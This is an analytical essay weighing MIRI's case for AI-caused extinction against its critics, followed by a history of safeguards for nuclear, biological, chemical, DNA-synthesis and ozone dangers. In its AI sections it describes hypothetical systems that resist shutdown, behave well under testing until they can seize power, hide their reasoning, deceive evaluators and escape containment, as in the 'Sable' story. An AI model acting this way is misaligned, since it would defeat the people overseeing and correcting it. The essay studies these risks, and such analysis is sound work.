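Competition could lead companies to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe, but that doesn't explain why superintelligence would kill everyone. People who consider that outcome almost certain argue that AI differs from earlier dangerous technologies. An AI system that pursues a goal may work to defeat any safeguard that gets in its way, whereas a bomb has no goals and doesn't try to get around its locks. An AI system that is good at AI research could also help build more capable successors, which a bomb can't do. And engineers have usually made machines safer by studying accidents, which they couldn't do if the first serious accident killed everyone.

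MIRI set out this case in *The Problem*, which it first posted in February 2025. Later that year its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argued for the same conclusion in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two works share an argument with five steps:

1. AI will not stop improving at the human level and will soon far surpass it.
2. A superintelligence will pursue its goals persistently.
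3. Present methods will give it goals that its developers did not intend.
4. Most such goals will give it reason to take over the world's resources and remove people.
5. It will be able to do so.

For the first step, *The Problem* cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. A critic in the essay's online discussion replied that Go is unusual, and that in most fields AI has taken years to go from doing a task at all to doing it better than people. A defender accepted that the essay had exaggerated, but maintained that the best humans are far below the highest ability possible. The dispute matters because a long period with AI near the human level would give people time to study and use it.

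The chess program Stockfish illustrates the second step. It always plays to win, and it changes its plans as soon as an opponent blocks them. MIRI argues that any system able to carry out long, difficult projects needs the same persistence. In its view, such a system would treat being switched off as an obstacle even if it had no fear of death, because it could not then finish its task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether informal and formal versions of this argument support fears of catastrophe, and suggests that a clearer account of the problem may call traditional arguments for existential risk into question. It also finds that some technical solutions carry a high "safety tax", a disadvantage that would tempt competing developers to leave them out.

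The book and *The Problem* both make extinction conditional. Kraus (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the book's claim covers any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present knowledge. *The Problem* has almost the same condition, and MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent only if governments fail to respond aggressively and soon. They want a worldwide ban and an "off switch", meaning the monitoring and legal powers needed to shut down frontier projects. They think solving alignment could take several generations of researchers.

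The near-certainty therefore depends on whether companies build superintelligence by present methods, which is still undecided. Someone who sees a 95 percent chance of extinction if they do, but only a 50 percent chance that they will, should put the chance of extinction by this route at about 48 percent.

### Whether training would produce the wrong goals

Developers train a modern AI system by letting an algorithm adjust billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, so they don't write its goals into it directly. *The Problem* distinguishes outer alignment, choosing the right goal to train for, from inner alignment, getting the system to adopt that goal. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour during training.

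The main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but it did not give people the goal of spreading them. People acquired, among other things, a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once helped them find nourishing food but now leads them to eat junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to acquire similarly strange tastes, which would cause harm only once the systems had new powers to satisfy them.

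Kraus objects that nobody supervised evolution, whereas AI engineers can pause training, examine the system, devise tests and make changes. Kraus adds that their employers have to sell useful products that comply with the law. MIRI replies that the engineers' checks mostly measure behaviour, and that a system able to recognise a test could behave well until it had a real chance to seize power. If developers penalise dangerous-looking reasoning during training, the system may learn to hide it.

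This reply explains how bad goals could survive testing, but not how often training would produce them. Evolution proves that selection can produce unintended goals, but a single case is a poor basis for estimating how often a supervised process would do the same. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers little evidence for the claim in its title. They have a commercial interest in the question, since their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs with AI. But Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also finds premises that the book doesn't fully explain.

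An AI's goals can also be wrong without being deadly. States often have conflicting goals and seek power, yet they rarely wipe each other out. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that states deter one another because they are comparably powerful, and that humanity might have no way to deter a superintelligence. They accept that the strength of the argument from power-seeking is unsettled. Some versions may fail if we assume total ignorance about what goals a system has. They add that a system would be more likely to become dangerous if people kept destroying, replacing and exploiting AI systems.

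A superintelligence that cared even slightly about people might spare them. MIRI considers this unlikely, and it also rejects the idea that people would survive by being useful trading partners. After cars replaced horses, the horses' survival depended on how much people cared about them. The dispute is therefore about whether training leaves any lasting concern for people. Learning from human writing and human approval could plausibly leave some, and extinction is nearly certain only if almost none of it survives as the system grows more capable.

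### Getting it right the first time

MIRI argues that developers can't rely on correcting bad goals as they discover them, because alignment has to work on "the first critical try", the first time a system is really able to take over. Before then, people can survive a failure and learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can't retrieve if a defect appears near Mars.

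Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, accepts that there is a first critical try. But in a passage quoted in the discussion of *The Problem*, he says people can learn something about alignment from the experiments and failures that come before it. Much of the disagreement is about how well those lessons carry over to the critical try.

In the same discussion, one participant compared AI to a dragon that people raise in their city. However slowly it grows and however much its keepers learn while it is small, they can't observe how it behaves with the power to burn down the city until it has that power. A critic answered that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions cause a failure only if they differ in a relevant way, so anyone making the argument has to identify that difference.

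The first participant then supposed that 24 things change when AI becomes able to take over, and that careful developers have seen early signs of twelve, imagined six more, and missed the other six. If each of the missed six had an independent 10 percent chance of defeating the safeguards, the safeguards would hold 53 percent of the time. At 1 percent each, they would hold 94 percent of the time. Surprises therefore make failure likely only if they are also severe.

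Deception is the difference most likely to matter. If a system is hiding its intentions, its good behaviour while weak is almost worthless as evidence, because a system with good intentions would behave the same way. The critic conceded this. But if developers could show that their systems were not working against them, later problems would be more like ordinary engineering faults, many of which show up early.

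Kraus doubts that there will be a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to kill everyone. A sudden jump in ability would create such a divide, as would a system that waited for its chance to take over. With slower progress, developers could improve their methods with each generation of systems. The critic in the online discussion thought that three years with AI near the human level would cut the chance of a takeover by about two-thirds.

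### Asking AI to do the safety research

AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next. MIRI argues that a system clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a middle stage in which systems can contribute real insights and are still aligned enough not to kill anyone.

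In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre uses a story to argue against the plan. A fern persuades a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will do what the fern needs only if its leaders happen to care about ferns.

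The story assumes that nobody corrects the errors that build up as each generation of AI passes its goals to the next. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of passing on the right goals, those goals would survive ten generations about 60 percent of the time. People who could detect and repair a failed step would do much better, so the plan depends on whether they can check the work. A computer can check a mathematical proof even if its author is untrustworthy, but no comparable check exists for whether a future system will remain loyal once it has the power to disobey. AI can therefore speed up the parts of safety research that people can verify, but it may do little to ensure this loyalty, on which everything else depends.

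### Whether a hostile system could kill everyone

*The Problem* compares a superintelligence, at minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. Each week would give them about two hundred years of thinking time. Experiments would slow them down, but they could rely on simulations and build tiny machines or engineered microbes that work and multiply quickly. A superintelligence would conceal its plans until it could win. It could prepare many attacks at once, and only one would have to succeed.

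Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus points out that people would have a chance to stop it at every stage. Developers could react to warning signs, companies and laboratories could tighten their security, and cheaper AI models could monitor Sable's messages and memory. Inventing self-replicating factories might also be slow, even for a system somewhat cleverer than any human.

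In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules, which Kraus considers implausible. The calls for a slowdown from Amodei and other company heads in September 2026 also suggest that society is more aware of the danger than it is in the story, though these calls will help only if they lead to action.

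Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to describe how other AI systems might also protect people. Suppose each superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 60 percent chance of surviving. If there are many, about 60 percent of them are aligned, and humanity survives with roughly 60 percent of the world's resources if they all bargain peacefully. The advantage of having many systems disappears if they fight, if misaligned ones are stronger, or if killing people is much easier than protecting them. It also disappears if every developer uses the same flawed method, because all the systems are likely to fail together.

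Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine which safeguards would have to fail. They give no probability of extinction and reject the idea that it is inevitable. For an AI system acting against its designers' wishes, one possible sequence involves six failures:

| Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Alignment | The system pursues aims its designers would reject |
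| Evaluation | Tests miss a dangerous ability, or managers override a correct warning |
| Containment | Operators give the system wide access because this makes it more useful |
| Governance | Regulators act late, or a company proceeds because it expects its rivals to |
| Intervention | Nobody able to act gets the warning in time, or parts of the system keep running |
| Preservation and recovery | Survivors lack what they need to continue |

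If each safeguard independently failed half the time, all six would fail together less than 2 percent of the time. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming independence, since several safeguards may rely on the same institutions, computers or mistaken beliefs. A superintelligence could also make several fail together by deceiving the evaluators, escaping containment and disabling the people who try to intervene. Other routes to disaster bypass some of the safeguards, such as a malicious user directing an AI system that follows instructions perfectly.

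The last failure separates a disaster from extinction. People live in scattered places, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. Even a catastrophe that killed billions would not cause extinction unless something also killed the survivors. If AI had a 50 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and one such catastrophe in five killed everyone, the chance of extinction by this route would be 10 percent.

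Living in scattered places protects people well against a plague or an economic collapse, but poorly against an opponent that stays in control afterwards. MIRI expects that rapidly multiplying machines could heat and pollute the Earth until no one could live on it, perhaps within months, even if the AI never set out to kill anyone. This would answer the objection that people are too scattered to all be killed, if a superintelligence could build those machines and had goals that required them. Evidence that AI can cause serious harm doesn't show that either condition would be met.

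### How confident the premises have to be

Even people who accept all five steps of MIRI's argument can differ in how confident they are in each. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 59 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 95 percent. To reach MIRI's 90 percent, the steps would need to average about 98 percent each.

The probabilities of the steps can be multiplied only if each is estimated assuming the earlier ones are true. People often estimate each step separately and then multiply, which ignores the links between the steps. If each of the five steps is 90 percent likely on its own, the whole argument could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent likely, depending on those links. It is 90 percent likely if all five steps depend on one fact, such as whether training reliably produces alien goals, so that they are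 either all true or all false. It is 50 percent likely if no two of the steps can be false together.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a strong argument look unlikely. Anyone who split the five steps into ten and still assigned 90 percent to each would get 35 percent, even though nothing about the world had changed.

There may also be several routes to extinction. Three independent routes, each with a 59 percent chance, would together give a 93 percent chance of extinction. But most routes to an AI takeover share their early steps. If three routes had the first three steps in common and differed only in the last two, the combined chance would be about 72 percent.

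*AI Survival Stories* (2025) lists four ways humanity could survive. Technical limits might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments might ban it, developers might align it, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Extinction requires all four to fail. If each had a 10 percent chance of success given that the others had failed, the chance of extinction would be 66 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 6 percent.

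Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree with a critic that this method gives an upper bound on the risk of extinction, because people might survive in some way not on the list. They doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They argue that someone who lists the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party will usually include the real one. But we know far more about parties than about superintelligence, so a short list of ways to survive is less likely to be complete.

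### When safeguards let the danger grow

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that safeguards could make matters worse, whereas most people debating these arguments assume that safeguards at least help. The three imagine a rock climber, certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she fell, so it would be kinder to refuse.

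Applied to AI, the argument has three main assumptions:

1. AI will eventually fail, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safeguards will make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.

Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of failing each year, and the number of deaths a failure would cause grows by 50 percent a year. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance to 40 percent would double the expected deaths in the first failure by delaying it. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) raises a related worry that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

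Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists think safeguards can improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net would limit the climber's injuries. Holists would judge a safeguard by all its consequences, including what people learn from a failure and what they gain from AI before that failure.

Cappelen and colleagues raise the same three difficulties against both the optimists and the mitigators. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices. The second, the perfection barrier, is that safety requires precision while destruction does not, so each further gain in reliability is harder to achieve. They compare this to aiming a dart at ever smaller targets. The third is that even if AI strengthens attack and defence equally, random fluctuations will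 sometimes put attack ahead.

These are serious reasons to expect failures, but they don't make eventual failure certain. If the chance of a disastrous fluctuation fell quickly enough, the cumulative risk would stay finite even if no safeguard was ever perfect. Whether safeguards are adequate also depends on more than how fast they improve relative to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that safeguards with a large enough margin can remain adequate while AI gains on them, and that safeguards that keep pace may have been inadequate from the start.

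The holists' reply reveals a deeper problem with refusing safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving only the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it still saves the village. They accept that the right choice here depends on all the attacks. Refusing a safeguard therefore helps only if a small disaster prevents or delays a larger one. A small disaster might do so by frightening governments into a ban. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humanity responds well to shocks, and if they are right, refusing safeguards would mostly add a smaller disaster before the one that causes extinction.

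Extinction also limits how much worse a failure can get. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that might kill her. Above that height, chalk can't make the fall any deadlier, but it may still delay it. They suggest that AI may have no such maximum because it could inflict endless suffering, but endless suffering is a different catastrophe from extinction.

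The third assumption also fails for some safeguards. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper pointed out that Yudkowsky's main proposal is to stop AI development. A pause would keep AI from becoming more powerful. The argument is strongest against safeguards that make a system easier to sell or expand without making it safe at higher levels of power.

### Losing control without dying out

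Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also argues that the present path leads to disaster, but he reaches a different end point. He is most confident that people could not control a superintelligence. He asks readers to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster, and compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors.

He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, which is roughly that a controller needs as many settings as the thing it controls has ways to vary. He says the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but admits that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. In practice, people control many things they can't follow in detail. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people can control a system effectively without approving its every action, provided they can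 set limits and enforce them. Aguirre's analogy is much stronger if the system is also trying to get around those limits.

Aguirre doesn't claim to know whether a superintelligence would treat people well or badly, but he argues that it would control the future. A permanent loss of human control could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. His argument that humans would lose control needs fewer steps than MIRI's argument for extinction, because it doesn't require the system to have any reason to kill.

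He also says AGI might go well if developers built it carefully and kept it under control, many parties agreed on how to govern it, and someone stopped it from developing into superintelligence. He thinks this is impossible under present conditions, so he proposes legal and hardware limits on the computing power that companies can use to train and run AI. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Companies could still build powerful tools that lack this combination, and humanity could make a deliberate decision later about whether to go further.

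## The record of nuclear, biological, chemical and other dangerous technologies

Aguirre's proposed limits on AI would be new, but governments and scientists have tried to restrain dangerous technologies for more than a century. The results of those efforts are the most direct test of the argument's first premise, that people have developed means of destruction faster than safeguards against them.

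The Civilization Research Institute's essay on past attempts to solve the world's problems, *Reality Check* (2025), gives the bleakest reading of that history. It finds no precedent for a strategy that could prevent the catastrophes now facing humanity, and argues that the usual remedies tend to create worse problems. The Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) is more cautious. It suggests that modern economies may be better at producing dangerous capabilities than safeguards, because a capability brings its developer profit or strategic advantage, while a safeguard mostly benefits rivals and people not yet born.

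The table asks the same four questions of seven cases.

| | When the danger was clear | First effective safeguard | What it relied on | The gap now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Antiquity | Vaccine, 1796; eradication, 1980 | A good vaccine and a virus that infects only people | Closed for the natural disease, partly reopened by DNA synthesis |
| Chemical weapons | 1915 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Inspection and supervised destruction | Mostly closed, with violations |
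| Biological weapons | About 1940 | None that anyone can verify; a ban since 1975 | Governments' promises | Open |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Locks and treaties, 1962 to 1970 | Scarce bomb material, engineering and deals between rivals | Narrowed after 1986, now reopening |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Few producers and workable substitutes | Closing |
| DNA made to order | 2002 | Voluntary screening, 2009 (partial) | Companies' goodwill | Open, with stricter US rules due in 2027 |
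| Mirror bacteria | 2024 | Scientists' call to refrain, 2024 | Restraint by the few people able to work on them | Nobody can make them yet |

The third column involves judgement. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for instance, banned the use of poison gas, but many members reserved the right to retaliate with it and nobody inspected their stocks, so the table lists 1997 as the date of the first effective safeguard. Counting the protocol would shorten the delay from 82 years to 10.

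### Nuclear weapons

Between 1945 and 1961, the power of the largest nuclear weapons grew far faster than any safeguard improved. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb a thousand times as powerful, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested one more than three thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

But nobody has tested a bigger bomb since 1961. As missiles became more accurate, designers moved to smaller warheads, and the total explosive power of the American stockpile fell by almost 90 percent between 1960 and the mid-1990s. The number of warheads in the world peaked later. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that it fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 by the start of 2026, a drop of 83 percent.

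*Reality Check* describes today's arsenal as thousands of times deadlier than the one at the start of the Cold War. That is plausible, but mostly because the first arsenal was so small: the United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947. Today's arsenal is less deadly than the one in 1986.

The early safeguards were crude, and some did little in practice. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the military to fit American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces with permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from arming a warhead without a code. Bruce Blair, who served as a missile launch officer in the 1970s, later said that the Air Force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denies this.

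Treaties limited access to nuclear weapons better than many people expected. Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies and the scarcity of bomb material.

Several nuclear incidents came close to disaster. In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one from exploding. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships harassing it, and the officer Vasili Arkhipov helped talk him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the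 officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

One can read these events as proof that the safeguards worked or that they nearly failed. We can't tell which reading is right from the absence of nuclear war. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since 1945, there would have been a 44 percent chance of avoiding one for 81 years. At 3 percent a year, the chance would still have been 8 percent. The record is good evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent, but we can't use it to tell a risk of 1 percent from one of 0.01 percent. These figures are also for any nuclear war, and not every nuclear war would cause extinction.

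Fear also produced some of the safeguards. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recounts how the United States pursued arms limits, test bans and curbs on proliferation after the Cuban crisis, and he calls for a similar détente over AI. Both sides survived that scare, but MIRI's argument about the first critical try is that humanity may not survive a comparable one with superintelligence.

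*Reality Check* objects that Cold War agreements merely moved the competition from the number of warheads to the missiles that carried them. This is partly true. The 1972 American–Soviet agreement froze the number of missile launchers, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile. But in 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and in 1991 to limit the warheads themselves. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the great majority of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the rivalry had eased. It is hard to tell how much the treaties caused the cuts and how much both followed from better relations.

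The gap is now reopening. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. The worldwide total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. *World nuclear forces*, from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, predicts that new warheads will probably soon outnumber those dismantled. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert.

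New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in early 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from an advocacy group, reports that President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association notes that their countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

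So a safeguard can weaken while the weapon remains. The knowledge of how to build a lock is hard to lose, but a treaty lasts only if governments keep choosing to renew it, and they have to do so for as long as the weapons exist.

### Smallpox and germ warfare

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, the World Health Organization began an intensive eradication campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The safeguard succeeded completely, but it took 181 years and the virus was an unusually easy target. It infects only people, so it could not persist in animals, and its rash made cases easy to find.

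The eradication of smallpox created a new vulnerability, because countries stopped vaccinating and most people alive today have no immunity. A release of the virus could do far more harm now than in 1970. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still officially hold samples.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or keeping germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and included work on smallpox as a weapon. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

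This is the best historical example of a rival signing a ban and carrying on in secret, as A. Nobody predicts. But the prediction that the other side would then rush back into making the weapons failed. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and it did not rush to resume making them when it began to suspect Soviet cheating. Its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, so it gave up little by stopping. A country that thought a rival's secret work would bring permanent dominance might have resumed its own.

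### DNA made to order

Guarding the last smallpox samples matters less once people can build a virus from its published genetic code. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order, mostly for medical research. In 2002 scientists used synthetic DNA to build poliovirus. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), making the genome cost $300,000 then, and the materials would cost less than $1,000 today. That is equivalent to the price halving about every three years.

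Other estimates of the fall in DNA synthesis prices differ. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports a drop from about $25 per base pair, or letter of the code, in 1999 to under $0.15. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports that prices have fallen more than a thousandfold since 2002, and that the number of people with the skills to assemble a virus has grown from dozens to many thousands. Prices vary with the length and quality of the DNA, which may explain some of the difference.

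Virus synthesis has also become faster. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (Hofman-Bang, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compares the poliovirus synthesis, which took more than two years, with the 2017 synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The horsepox genome is 28 times as long, but synthesizing it reportedly took less than six months and cost about $100,000.

The main safeguard is screening, in which a supplier checks each order against a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Its history is a good example of Ogburn's cultural lag:

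- In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. Five large suppliers formed a consortium to screen orders in 2009.
- The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. It later made screening a condition of federal research funding, then withdrew the requirement in 2025, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.
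- In 2024 there was still no country that required suppliers to screen orders, 17 years after an American advisory board had recommended it, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*.
- On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

The price of the DNA therefore fell several hundredfold between the first demonstration and one government's firm rule. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the rule requires researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters, and their screening software must report flagged orders to the authorities. The rule also covers benchtop machines that print DNA. But private companies and individuals who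 take no federal money can still buy from anyone, and a later president could revise the policy.

Screening came slowly for roughly the reason the Australian Treasury lecture gives. The supplier pays for screening, while the benefit goes to everyone who avoids a disease because of it. IFP adds that suppliers see little risk, since there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

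*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that the consortium represents most of the world market, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. IFP's modelling suggests that screening by 10 or 20 percent of companies achieves almost nothing, but that the benefit rises quickly above 50 or 60 percent. IFP recommends aiming for 80 percent and keeping attackers unsure which companies don't screen.

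Reporting dangerous orders to the authorities matters as much as refusing them, as a rough calculation shows. If 80 percent of companies screen orders and each of those catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones, a buyer who chooses a company at random has a 28 percent chance of success. Three attempts raise the chance to 63 percent if refusals have no consequences, but it stays at 28 percent if the first refusal leads to an arrest.

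The gap could now narrow. IFP counts about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, roughly 70 percent of them in the United States, China and the European Union, so a few governments could regulate most of the market. Bills before Congress would extend screening to private buyers. Sam Altman, the Nobel laureate David Baker and others called for such a law in June 2026 in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had already bought better screening software for this reason.

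Even perfect screening would only delay the threat. IFP considers vaccines, treatments and protective equipment the lasting solution, but notes that poor countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccine during the fastest vaccination campaign in history.

Mirror life is the one biological case in which scientists gave a warning before anyone had the capability. The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They asked colleagues not to create one and funders not to fund the work. Some of them had previously worked towards mirror life. They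 thought it was at least a decade away and would take a large, expensive effort by rare specialists, so restraint by a small number of people could be enough to prevent it for now. Their request is not binding, and restraint will become harder as the tools improve.

### Chemical weapons and the ozone layer

In April 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, and by the end of the First World War gas had killed about 90,000 people. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, 82 years after Ypres. It bans possession as well as use, and lets an international body inspect chemical plants. Member countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

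Those were only the declared stocks. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but international investigators found that its air force used sarin in 2017. In 2018 attackers used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. The convention has made chemical weapons rarer without eliminating them. That is adequate for a weapon that kills people in one place, but not for one that could end civilisation in a single use.

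Armies also had less reason to keep gas than to keep nuclear bombs. Wind can blow gas back onto the troops who release it, masks and suits protect trained soldiers, and the largest powers already had nuclear weapons, which are much more destructive. The Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore weak evidence that states would give up a technology that promised a decisive advantage.

The ozone layer is a more encouraging case. It blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

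The first version of the Montreal Protocol required only a partial cut in CFCs, but members tightened it repeatedly as the science and the substitutes improved. They have now phased out nearly 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. A United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018, scientists noticed new emissions of a banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

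*Reality Check* mentions campaigns to ban CFCs as part of the environmental movement's work, but it judges the movement by total chemical pollution, which has kept growing. By that measure, no single success can count. Yet the protection of the ozone layer shows that safeguards can catch up with a worldwide danger.

Several circumstances helped. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell the replacements, and anyone with the right instruments could detect cheating by measuring CFCs in the air. Above all, the damage was gradual. The treaty came 13 years after the warning and full recovery will come about 90 years after the warning, without irreversible global harm in the meantime. A sudden danger would not allow such a delay or repeated corrections.

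### Deadlier weapons and the number of dead

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure the long-run trend in the destructive power of weapons by giving each weapon a theoretical lethality index, roughly the number of people it could disable in an hour in an endless, tightly packed crowd. The index combines the weapon's rate of fire, range, accuracy, reliability and the number of people each strike could hit. A sword scores about 20, a machine gun of the First World War about 3,500, and a one-megaton nuclear bomb about 700 million.

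The share of a force killed or wounded per day fell even as the index rose. In the seventeenth century an army could easily lose more than a tenth of its men in a day's battle, whereas in the Second World War large forces typically lost a few percent a day or less. If casualties had followed the index, modern battles would have wiped out whole armies within minutes. Dupuy attributed the fall mainly to dispersion. Soldiers spread out, dug in and stopped standing in lines, and by the Second World War an army of a given size occupied about 3,000 times as much ground as in antiquity.

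Dupuy's figures are some of the best evidence that a rise in destructive power doesn't have to cause an equal rise in harm. But they make modern war look less deadly than it is, because they measure losses per day, and an old battle was often over in a day while a modern one can last for months. A force that loses 15 percent in a one-day battle loses a smaller share of its men than one that loses 1 percent a day for a month. The daily rate also leaves out civilians, who can't disperse as armies do because cities can't move. And armies learned to disperse by suffering terrible losses. The British had more than 57,000 men killed, wounded or missing on the first day of the Somme in 1916, and the survivors changed their tactics.

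Scholars disagree about whether war as a whole has become less deadly. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run, and that the absence of war between great powers since 1945 is part of that decline. He credited trade, stronger states and changing attitudes, among other causes. War deaths per person have been far lower in most years since 1945 than in the 1940s.

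A handful of enormous wars account for most of the deaths, which makes a trend hard to detect. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). Among the large wars in his data, about 30 percent of those that reach a given death toll also reach ten times that toll, so a single war can largely determine the average. Clauset calculated that the long peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance.

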